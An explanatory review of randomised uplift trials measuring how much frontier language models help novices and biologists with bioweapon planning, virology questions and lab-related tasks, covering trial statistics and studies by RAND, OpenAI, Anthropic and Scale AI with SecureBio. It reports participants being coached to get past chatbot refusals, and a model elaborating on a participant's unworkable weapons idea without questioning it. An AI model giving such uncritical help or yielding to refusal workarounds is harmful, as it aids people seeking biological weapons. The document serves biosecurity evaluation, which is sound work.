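# Randomised trials of how much frontier AI models help people in biology, chemistry and other non-coding fields

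## What an uplift trial measures

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with a model and what the same people would have achieved without it. The models are nearly always large language models (LLMs), like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most trials use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at the time.

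Researchers have run such trials in law, medicine, customer service and other fields, but much of the demand comes from biosecurity. Governments and AI companies want to know whether a chatbot could bring an untrained person close to being able to make a dangerous pathogen. The field is small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them on biology. The studies had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

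An uplift trial might randomly assign 200 volunteers who have never worked in a laboratory to two arms of 100. People in the internet-only arm can use search engines, videos and articles but no AI model, while those in the model arm can also use a chatbot. Everyone gets the same equipment and two weeks to keep a dish of harmless cells alive. A judge who does not know who had the chatbot then counts the successes. If 30 people succeed in the model arm and 20 in the internet-only arm, the best estimate is that access to the chatbot raised the success rate by 10 percentage points.

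A trial needs a second group because uplift can't be observed in a single person. Each volunteer has two possible results, Y(1) with the model and Y(0) without it, and their uplift is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of these results ever happens, because a person can learn a task for the first time only once. Statisticians call the other result the counterfactual. A trial therefore estimates the average uplift instead. Random assignment doesn't depend on talent, patience or knowledge of biology, so the two groups differ on average only in their access to the model. The internet-only group's success rate can then serve as an estimate of how the model group would have done without the chatbot. If volunteers picked their own group, the keener ones might all pick the chatbot, and the difference in success rates would combine the effect of the model with the effect of their keenness. Testing the same people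 before and after they get a model doesn't isolate the model's effect, because people improve with practice.

The uplift a trial measures depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Almost any model would look impressive against people with no reference material. Trials on dangerous capabilities give the comparison group the internet because the goal is to measure what a model adds to information that is already public. Keeping AI out of that group has become harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how developers report chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can open a commercial chatbot at home. If the internet-only group gets useful help from AI, the trial will understate uplift.

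### Why a benchmark cannot stand in for a trial

Developers can test a model much more quickly with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which the model is scored with no human user involved. The best-known one in this area is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions about laboratory work with viruses, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each question comes with four to ten statements and the model has to pick out every true one. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except an LLM or a colleague.

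In spring 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists tested on questions from their own specialities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, cites this result as the reason for running a laboratory trial. The result doesn't show what a novice can do with o3, because the novice has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and then carry out the procedure by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that such tests cover factual knowledge and short tasks on a screen but leave out tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by doing or watching and that is hard to put into text.

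A model's benchmark score can overstate how well a person using the model would do on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues had ten people without a science background answer questions from several benchmarks, alternating between working with and without models. Using models raised their performance about fourfold on one of the benchmarks, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but across the study, models alone often beat the novices using them. A benchmark score can also understate what a person could do with models, because a benchmark usually puts each question to the model once, while a determined person can go back and forth with several models for hours.

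A model that knows less virology than a virologist is unlikely to turn a beginner into one, and METR notes that companies could until recently use low benchmark scores to help rule out risk. Once models outscore experts, benchmarks no longer provide that reassurance, but a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists benchmark scores alongside trial results. The virology score rises from roughly 30% for a 2024 model to 52% for a 2026 one, while the entry for uplift changes from "no significant" to "modest".

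### How to read a result

The invented trial above is enough to explain most of the statistics that real trials report, with one addition. Suppose that some participants quit, all of them before succeeding.

| | Model arm | Internet-only arm |
|---|---|---|
| People randomised | 100 | 100 |
| People who stayed to the end | 75 | 90 |
| Successes | 30 | 20 |
| Success rate, everyone randomised | 30% | 20% |
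| Success rate, those who stayed | 40% | 22% |

Among everyone randomised, the difference is 10 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the success rate in the model arm divided by the rate in the internet-only arm, is 30/20 = 1.5. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome was often death. The two measures can give different impressions. Going from 1 success in 100 to 3 triples the rate but adds only two successes, while going from 60 to 80 adds twenty with a ratio of only 1.33. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, similarly argues that a state weapons programme may get little relative uplift because it starts from a high level, yet a modest improvement for the programme could matter more than a large one for a beginner.

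Chance also affects the result, because a different 200 volunteers would have produced somewhat different counts. The confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.92 to 2.46. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The data are therefore consistent with a model that slightly lowers the success rate, more than doubles it, or has an effect anywhere in between.

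The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. Here it is about 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. People often misread it as the probability that the model is useless. Researchers who ask only whether the model helps, not whether it hurts, can use a one-sided test, which roughly halves the p-value. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims about what AI access causes.

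It is easy to read too much into a result that misses the significance threshold. If the true success rates are 20% and 30%, a trial with 100 people per arm would reach significance only about 37% of the time. That percentage is the trial's statistical power, and it means the trial would usually miss a real effect that raises the success rate by half. This is why *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers state what a study did and did not have the power to show.

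The problem is worse in very small trials. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*), three of five people with a model finished on their first attempt, against one of five without. The risk ratio is 3, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about half the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies and that researchers should collect detailed observations instead. Such observations seem right for finding out where people get stuck, but they can't show whether a model doubles the success rate, which is often what a developer needs to know.

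People who quit can also bias the result. Among those who stayed, the risk ratio rises to 1.8 and the p-value falls to about 0.01, so the experiment looks like a clear success for the model. Twenty-five people left the model arm and ten left the other, and if those who left were mostly the weakest, losing them raised the model arm's success rate. Randomisation makes the groups comparable at the start, but they may not be comparable after people quit. The safer main analysis therefore keeps everyone in their assigned group and counts those who quit as failures. Statisticians call this intention-to-treat, and it estimates the effect of offering people a model, whether or not they use it.

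The effect on people who use the model is a separate quantity. If 80 of the 100 people in the model arm had opened the chatbot, and nobody in the other arm had one, the 10-point gap would imply an effect of 10/0.8 = 12.5 points among users. This assumes that being offered the chatbot had no effect on the 20 who didn't open it.

The choice of analysis affected statistical significance in the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran. The risk ratio for growing cells was 1.25 among everyone randomised (one-sided P = 0.059) and 1.28 among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (P = 0.025). Dropout was nearly equal between the arms, at 13 people and 12. The ratio hardly changed but the p-value fell below 0.05, which is a good reason to look at the ratio before the p-value.

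### The dispute over the word "uplift"

Researchers do not agree on what "uplift" covers. Paskov and colleagues use "human uplift study" for any randomised or similar evaluation of how AI affects people's performance on a task, harmful or not. They call the term "a misnomer" because some of these studies find no improvement.

Other researchers use "uplift" only for help with causing harm. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon and Nemesys Insights define it as the increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, compared with using public tools alone. By that definition, a chatbot that helps a student make a vaccine provides no uplift. They also distinguish help with writing a new plan from help with improving an existing one, since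 a model could be good at one and poor at the other. Romero-Severson and colleagues reserve "real uplift" for practical laboratory skill, as opposed to a better grasp of theory, and say that the notion only becomes clear once someone has specified who the attacker is and what resources they have.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has the fullest account of the confusion over what "uplift" means. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) framed uplift studies around bad actors. Anthropic has a similar focus but gave no methodological definition. OpenAI rarely used the word, and used it to mean a change in performance between model versions, with no people involved. The guidelines avoid "uplift" because it presumes improvement, and prefer "treatment effect", which can be negative. Under the guidelines, a proper claim names the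 population, the task, the kind of access, the outcome, the comparison and the period. The concern about presuming improvement is fair but easy to handle, since uplift can take negative values. Leaving out the population or the comparison is a bigger problem, because two studies can then report "uplift" and have almost nothing in common.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that developers measure "harmful capability uplift", the extra ability to cause harm that a user gets from a frontier model beyond what conventional tools already allow. Benchmarks don't measure this, for the reasons above. Neither does red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into producing harmful output, because testers usually stop once the output appears and don't check what a person could have done with a search engine.

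Vaccaro and colleagues' design has three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether participants contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. The main measure is the ratio U = HAI/H, where HAI is the performance of people with the model and H is the performance of people without it. When H is zero the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the model has made something newly possible, which calls for the closest scrutiny. They also want trials to have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would worry anyone, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. They would require a developer who wants to claim safety to pass an equivalence test by showing that the effect lies within limits fixed in advance. The invented trial would fail such a test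 if the limit were a doubling, because its interval extends past 2.

The emphasis on false negatives is well founded, but the ratio has problems. Vaccaro and colleagues say that it allows comparison across tasks with different measures, but this is true only if the scale has a true zero. If graders give two plans 4 and 2 points on a scale that starts at 0, U is 2. If the scale starts at 1 instead, and every mark is one point higher, U for the same plans is 5/3, or about 1.7. A small sample can also make U infinite, since no successes among ten people is compatible with a true success rate of around a quarter.

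Their example of a smallest worrying effect is U ≥ 5, a fivefold increase, which is impossible when the internet-only arm succeeds more than 20% of the time. They also list nine public evaluations of models on harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size, and only one of the nine released its data. The highest ratio among them is 2.5, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on plans for acquiring bioweapons, so a trial just large enough to detect a fivefold effect could easily have missed it.

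## Trials in which people write plans and experts grade them

The ratio of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 comes from a trial in which participants wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon and specialists graded it. Nobody did any laboratory work. Such trials need only computers, some days or weeks of people's time and a few qualified graders. They test people as well as the model, without using dangerous materials. But the outcome is an expert's opinion of a document, and it depends heavily on how the expert scores a plan with one fatal mistake.

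### The two studies of 2024

The first two studies tested models that are now long out of date, but later trials copied much of their design. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND, an American policy research institute, asked 12 teams of three researchers to play malicious groups planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023, which RAND identifies only as LLM A and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. The chatbots kept their safeguards, but every team received advice on prompting and on getting past refusals.

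Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). At a two-day meeting, the experts who had given a plan its lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, and then everyone scored it again. Mouton and colleagues combined biological feasibility B and operational feasibility O into a viability score, the geometric mean √(B × O), which penalises plans that are strong in one area but very weak in the other. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability was 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

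| Viability score | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams (p = 0.64). No plan came close to a satisfactory score. The scores in the table imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better, so the trial could not rule out a fair-sized effect in either direction. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a change of about one point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Twenty times seems closer, since the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the effect.

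Differences between teams were larger than any effect of the chatbots. RAND added three more teams to Scenario 3. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a chatbot. The third was very good at getting answers out of LLMs but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. That score is not directly comparable with the others, because only four experts graded the plan and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. From the chat logs and interviews, the researchers concluded that the team did well because it read the scientific literature carefully, and that the chatbot had contributed little. In all, three teams used LLM B on this scenario, and they scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24.

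The scores alone don't support Mouton and colleagues' conclusion that planning a biological attack was beyond what the LLMs of summer 2023 could help with. With only 12 teams, one would expect a null result even if the models helped a little. LLM A also refused so many detailed questions that its teams often went back to searching the web, so the trial was a better test of a public chatbot with its safeguards on than of what the underlying model knew. The chat logs are better evidence for the conclusion, since the researchers found nothing critical in them that the internet-only teams could not have found for themselves. They also accept that their results could not rule out a risk. RAND published short excerpts of the chats but not the prompts that got past refusals.

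OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had more participants and shorter tasks. Fifty participants were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. Participants worked alone on five tasks that covered the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Each task took roughly 20 to 30 minutes, and participants did all five in one supervised session of up to five hours.

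Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. Its specialist graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert confirmed the scores. The two main measures, each scored from 1 to 10, were accuracy (whether an answer contained the key steps) and completeness (whether it contained the practical detail needed to carry them out). The accuracy score partly accounted for fatal mistakes, because anyone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps that depended on it.

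| Average gain with GPT-4 (10-point scale) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness | +0.82 | +0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, and GPT-4 had no clear effect on how long people took, how difficult they found the tasks or how original their answers were. The accuracy result, however, depends on whether the analysis corrects for multiple comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 possible comparisons, and with that many tests a few will fall below 0.05 by chance. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold for all 50 would be 0.001. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, without a correction. The study gives weak evidence of a small real gain and shows why researchers should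 choose one main outcome before they see the data.

The larger gain for experts is hard to interpret because the two groups used different models. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. Neither version could browse the web or run code.

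OpenAI also doubts that the gain in completeness is entirely real. Language models write long, detailed answers, whereas someone working from web pages may find a detail, understand that it matters and still not write it down. A marking scheme that awards points for written details will therefore favour participants who used the model. The same problem can affect any trial that grades written answers, even if the graders don't know which group each participant was in.

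The results of OpenAI's study and RAND's trial are more compatible than their headline findings suggest. OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift" and RAND reported no significant difference, but RAND's trial could only detect changes of about one point or more on its 9-point scale. It could easily have missed an effect like the one OpenAI measured in experts.

OpenAI offered its data for download but withheld the task list and the marking scheme. It also based each task on a different biological agent and process, so nobody could assemble the answers into one working plan. This is a sensible precaution, but it meant no participant had to make all the stages fit together, which may be the hardest part of planning.

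### Trials in developers' system cards

Since then, the main trials of this kind have appeared in system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model. Such trials remain rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies, listed one trial for Anthropic in July 2025 and none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. The count presumably covered only recent models, since it left out OpenAI's work on GPT-4. Meta said it assessed whether Llama 4 could help malicious actors with such weapons, but it published no scores or participant numbers, so outsiders cannot judge how good the work was.

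The institute listed the trial for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic recruited outside participants, whom it calls novices, through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude that had no safeguards and could use extended reasoning and a research tool. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

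Scores averaged 25% ± 13% in the internet-only group, 42% ± 11% in the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% in the group with Opus 4. Anthropic reports ratios to the internet-only score of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. In its earlier trial with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the ratio was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic judged the Opus 4 result too close to its limits to rule out dangerous help to people with basic technical training, and it released the model with stronger safeguards.

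Anthropic does not define the "±" in its account of the trial, and the strength of the evidence depends heavily on what it means. If 13 points is the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores varied, and each group had nine people, the 38-point gap between the Opus 4 and internet groups is about six times its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. If 13 points is instead the standard error of each group's average, the gap is only about twice its own standard error, which is borderline.

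Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk, but because the internet-only group scored 25%, the ratio could not have exceeded 4.

Anthropic keeps some of its thresholds and results in this area private and shares the full assessment with its outside testing partners. The public account includes averages, spreads and a chart of failures but no plans or marking scheme, so readers can't check whether the extra 38 points came from the hard parts of the task or from easy ones that a chatbot covers thoroughly.

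Later trials used more knowledgeable participants. Anthropic listed a virology trial for Claude Opus 4.5 among its tests for ASL-4, the safety level that covers help to state weapons programmes and similarly equipped teams. Anthropic describes the task and compares three models in the card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). Biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recreating a virus that is hard to make but already described in published research.

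Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 "critical-failure gates", each covering a mistake that would by itself ruin the procedure. The rubric therefore deals with fatal mistakes more directly than any of the earlier scoring systems.

| Group | Size | Days in which to use the 16 hours | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
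| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview without people | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

Six other biologists used only the internet, and the earlier Opus 4.5 trial had its own internet-only group of 11. The Mythos Preview group, which used a version without safeguards, wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. None of the protocols was complete.

Protocols written with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those written with the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic cautions that the trial conditions differed, and with ten people in each group, chance could also explain a gap of one failure. The improvement from 6.6 to 4.3 should be treated with the same caution about chance, although that comparison is cleaner because both groups worked under the same conditions. While the average improved, the best protocol written with either model still had two critical failures.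 The best result matters because an attacker needs only one protocol that works.

Mythos Preview working alone, with an expanded set of tools, did about as well as biologists using it. Its five protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the protocols those biologists wrote. If more runs give the same result, the biologists added little to what the model could write alone.

The failure counts are more reliable than the overall scores or the ratios between them, because Anthropic states the counts outright but shows the scores in a chart. The figures in circulation for Mythos Preview are 0.64 of the available points with the model and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for the model working alone. The 0.37 and 0.27 may belong to the two internet-only groups. If 0.27 is the right comparison,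 the ratio is about 2.4. The reported gain for Opus 4.5 was 1.97-fold.

Anthropic also calls a second study of Mythos Preview an uplift trial. Ten biologists with PhD-level training had up to 16 hours with the model to write a detailed plan involving a catastrophic biological agent, and several outside experts graded the plans. The graders did not judge any plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic mentions no comparison group, so the graders had to guess how much of a plan's quality came from the model. The study therefore provides useful evidence of how good the plans were but little evidence of uplift.

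Anthropic has become more worried about its later models. It wrote that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The company still judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. An outside critique, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, argues that most of the corresponding finding for the next version depends on red-teaming by experts and non-experts. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which announces a further version, describes biological capabilities advanced enough for someone to misuse them to create dangerous weapons. If such judgments rest mainly on expert opinion, the small trials in the system cards contribute less to them than their prominence suggests.

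### Whether a better plan means a more dangerous person

A well-graded plan shows that someone can find the relevant information, choose between approaches and put the steps in order, but not that they could obtain the materials, avoid detection or do the laboratory work. Mouton and colleagues expect carrying out an attack to be harder than planning it. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information was already online. Because bioterrorism is nevertheless rare, OpenAI suspects that the real obstacles are access to laboratories and practical expertise. The historical record fits this view. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36 used a biological weapon, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero.

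Anthropic also accepts this limitation. It calls text-based trials substantially weaker stand-ins for real situations, and says that even a perfect protocol in the virology task would leave a large gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out. Experts disagree about the size of that gap. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic reports that the experts it surveyed generally considered tacit knowledge important, but some thought people overstate it as a barrier.

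A more basic problem is that the plans may be unworkable even on paper. The people with Opus 4 scored 63% and the other group scored 25%, but if every plan in both groups contains a mistake that would make it fail, neither group has a working plan. A partly finished weapon doesn't do a proportional share of the damage, so on this view the higher score is no evidence of greater danger.

That argument is too hasty, as a simple calculation using the virology trial shows. Suppose a protocol works only if it passes all 18 gates, and a participant has the same independent chance of failing each one. With an average of 6.6 failures, the chance of failing any given gate is about 37%, so the chance of passing them all is (1 − 0.367)¹⁸, or about 0.03%. With an average of 4.3 failures, the chance of passing them all is about 0.7%. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the average had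 fallen below 1.8. With an average of 1.8, the chance is about 15%.

The chance of a flawless protocol therefore rises about 27-fold between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview but stays below 1%. Another improvement of about the same size would make it substantial. This calculation treats mistakes as independent. In practice, someone who misunderstands one step will probably get related steps wrong too, which makes flawless protocols more common than calculated for a given average number of mistakes. Whatever the exact figures, when many things all have to go right, scores can climb steadily for several generations of models while almost nobody produces a working plan, and then working plans can become common quite quickly. Higher scores among flawed plans are therefore poor evidence that people are dangerous now, but better evidence that they might be after another improvement or two.

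The trials also stop when participants hand in their plans. A real attacker would try something, see it fail and go back to the model for help. Success would then depend on whether the attacker can notice and fix mistakes, which a count of failures in a first draft doesn't measure. A biologist might spot an error that a beginner would follow for months. The model may not point it out either. Graders of the catastrophic plans found cases where Mythos Preview elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Convincing but wrong advice could even make a beginner less dangerous by wasting their time. In RAND's Scenario 1, the team with LLM B was pleased with the information it got but received the lowest viability score of the 12 main teams.

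The grades are also uncertain. The group discussion at RAND changed scores by more than twice the difference between teams with and without a chatbot. Anthropic compared the model's answers with people's on a separate set of weapons questions and concluded that human grading made the scores unreliable. Using several independent graders per plan would help, but it would not show whether higher-graded plans work better in practice. To test that directly, researchers could have people write protocols for a harmless procedure, have experts grade them, and then watch the same people carry them out. If the grades predicted success in the lab, developers could rely much more on written trials, which are far cheaper to run.

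## Trials on biology questions and computer-based tasks

Researchers can avoid disputes over grading by asking questions with known answers. Zhang and colleagues did this in a study by Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and the biosecurity group SecureBio. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). None of the trials of written plans found an effect that large, but the ratio depends heavily on how poorly the internet-only novices scored.

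### How the study worked

The study had 57 participants in two groups. Ten were non-scientists, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology. They alternated between conditions and spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions. The other 47 had a science or engineering background and could program in Python. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most did a single long coding task.

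There were eight task sets in all. The coding tasks included three from *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of practical molecular biology done with software and laboratory robots.

| Task set | What participants did | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshoot virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Solve practical problems in work with pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
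| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Answer questions on laboratory techniques and calculations | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Interpret papers, figures and DNA sequences | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| World Class Biology | Write short answers to research questions | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Write code for biology tasks | 3 | 5 hours |
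| Long-Form Virology | Work through a virus design problem in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

People in the model arm could compare answers from several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every half hour, participants in both arms recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it. They could stop before the time limit once they felt they were no longer making progress.

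### Results by task set

Novices with models did better on every task set except Long-Form Virology, one of eight, where there was no gain. The gains were large on the two tests about viruses and pathogens and on the ABC-Bench task of designing DNA fragments.

| | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 |
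| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

Models also helped with the ABC-Bench task on programming a laboratory robot. On the third task, about DNA-order screening, everyone in both arms scored zero.

Participants with only internet access scored 5.1% on the virology test, close to what guessing would produce. They had to pick every true statement, so a question with five statements has 32 possible selections and a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements each person would have to add or remove to reach the correct answer. By this measure, people with models were closer than those with only internet access at every half-hourly check, so the gain did not come from the all-or-nothing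 marking.

On most task sets, the scores of people with models kept rising as they spent more time, while the scores of people with only the internet hardly changed. A trial that limits each task to half an hour, as OpenAI's GPT-4 study did, could therefore miss some of the benefit.

Four of the benchmarks had scores from experts who could use the internet but not models, and the novices with models outscored them on three. The novices scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2% on the virology test, and 41.3% against 31.0% on the pathogen test. The experts scored higher on the molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so the extra time may explain some of the novices' lead. The novices may also not have learned much biology. One participant who used models on the pathogen test wrote that it felt more like finding answers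 than learning the principles.

### What the multiple of 4.16 means

Zhang and colleagues say the novices became 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer in the model arm divided by the odds in the internet-only arm. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are p/(1 − p), so someone who is right 20% of the time has odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

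Researchers usually estimate an adjusted odds ratio with a logistic regression, which can take this form:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × M + person + question

Here M is 1 if the participant had access to models and 0 otherwise, and the last two terms allow for some people being better and some questions being harder. The odds ratio is e raised to the power b. Zhang and colleagues don't give the regression behind the 4.16 figure, but they used this kind for yes-or-no measures of participants' notes.

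After adjustment, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, which is about 3.5 times as high, not 4.16 times.

A low starting score inflates an odds ratio, just as it inflates a risk ratio. Suppose models add 15 percentage points to novices' scores on two tests. On a hard test, novices go from 5% to 20%, so the risk ratio is 4 and the odds ratio is 4.75. On an easier test, they go from 50% to 65%, so the risk ratio is 1.3 and the odds ratio is 1.9.

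Ratios are also unstable when few people succeed without a model. About two people answered each of the 60 virology questions. If half the answers came from each condition, the internet-only score of 5.1% represents about three correct answers. Two more correct guesses would have raised it to 8.3% and cut the ratio from 5.4 to 3.3. The gain in percentage points is the better figure to quote because it would have fallen only from 23 to 19.

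### Models alone and novices using them

On most of the task sets with data, the best model working alone scored higher than novices who had models to help them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Novices would have nearly doubled their molecular biology score by copying the best model's answers. Medical trials have found a similar gap.

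Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the models too little. In the model arm, 83% of participants said at some point that they had checked a model's answer, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe. Deferring to the models was associated with higher scores. This explanation seems plausible, but comparing novices with the best model also favours the models, because researchers can pick the best one after seeing the results, whereas a novice has to choose without knowing which it is. On the pathogen test, where the comparison is with the average model, novices and models scored about the same, at 41.3% and 41.1%.

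The novices scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21.1% for the best model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. The evidence is weak because there were only 18 questions and the gap is about one question. Some participants had also found questions from this benchmark posted online in full.

The gap can be even wider when a model works as an agent, able to plan, run code and use other software by itself. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents beat the median expert on all three kinds of ABC-Bench task, including the DNA-screening task on which every novice scored zero. Those agents had tools that a chatbot user lacks, and the tests may have included newer models. Even so, the novices' scores are a poor guide to what a person could achieve by handing the whole task to an agent.

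Participants in both arms were overconfident, so relying more on the models would not have solved everything. When participants said they were 100% sure, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those with only the internet about 35%. In a real project, a novice would act on many wrong answers without suspecting they were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards did little to hinder participants, because 89.6% of those with models showed no sign of difficulty in getting past them. This figure comes from an automated reading of participants' notes, so it includes anyone who had difficulty but didn't mention it. The same method found refusals by a model in the notes of 22% of internet-only participants, who had no model to use. When the researchers gave the Long-Form Virology problem directly to four models, two refused most or all of it. The safeguards may have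 had little to block in ordinary troubleshooting questions.

### How far to trust the results

The ten non-scientists switched conditions in a fixed order, so this part of the study does not meet the definition of a randomised trial in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which requires random assignment. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, nevertheless counts the study as one. Alternating conditions lets each person serve as their own comparison, so differences in talent largely cancel out. But participants could tell which condition was coming next. They could also carry over what a model had taught them to a later question without one, which would make the measured effect too small.

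A bias in the other direction seems more worrying. Participants know whether they have a chatbot, and those who expect to fail without one may not try as hard. Most participants in written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, and they could stop when they felt stuck. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to keep searching. One internet-only participant in a coding task described web searches as completely ineffective. Paying for correct answers would encourage effort, though it would also make secret use of a chatbot more tempting.

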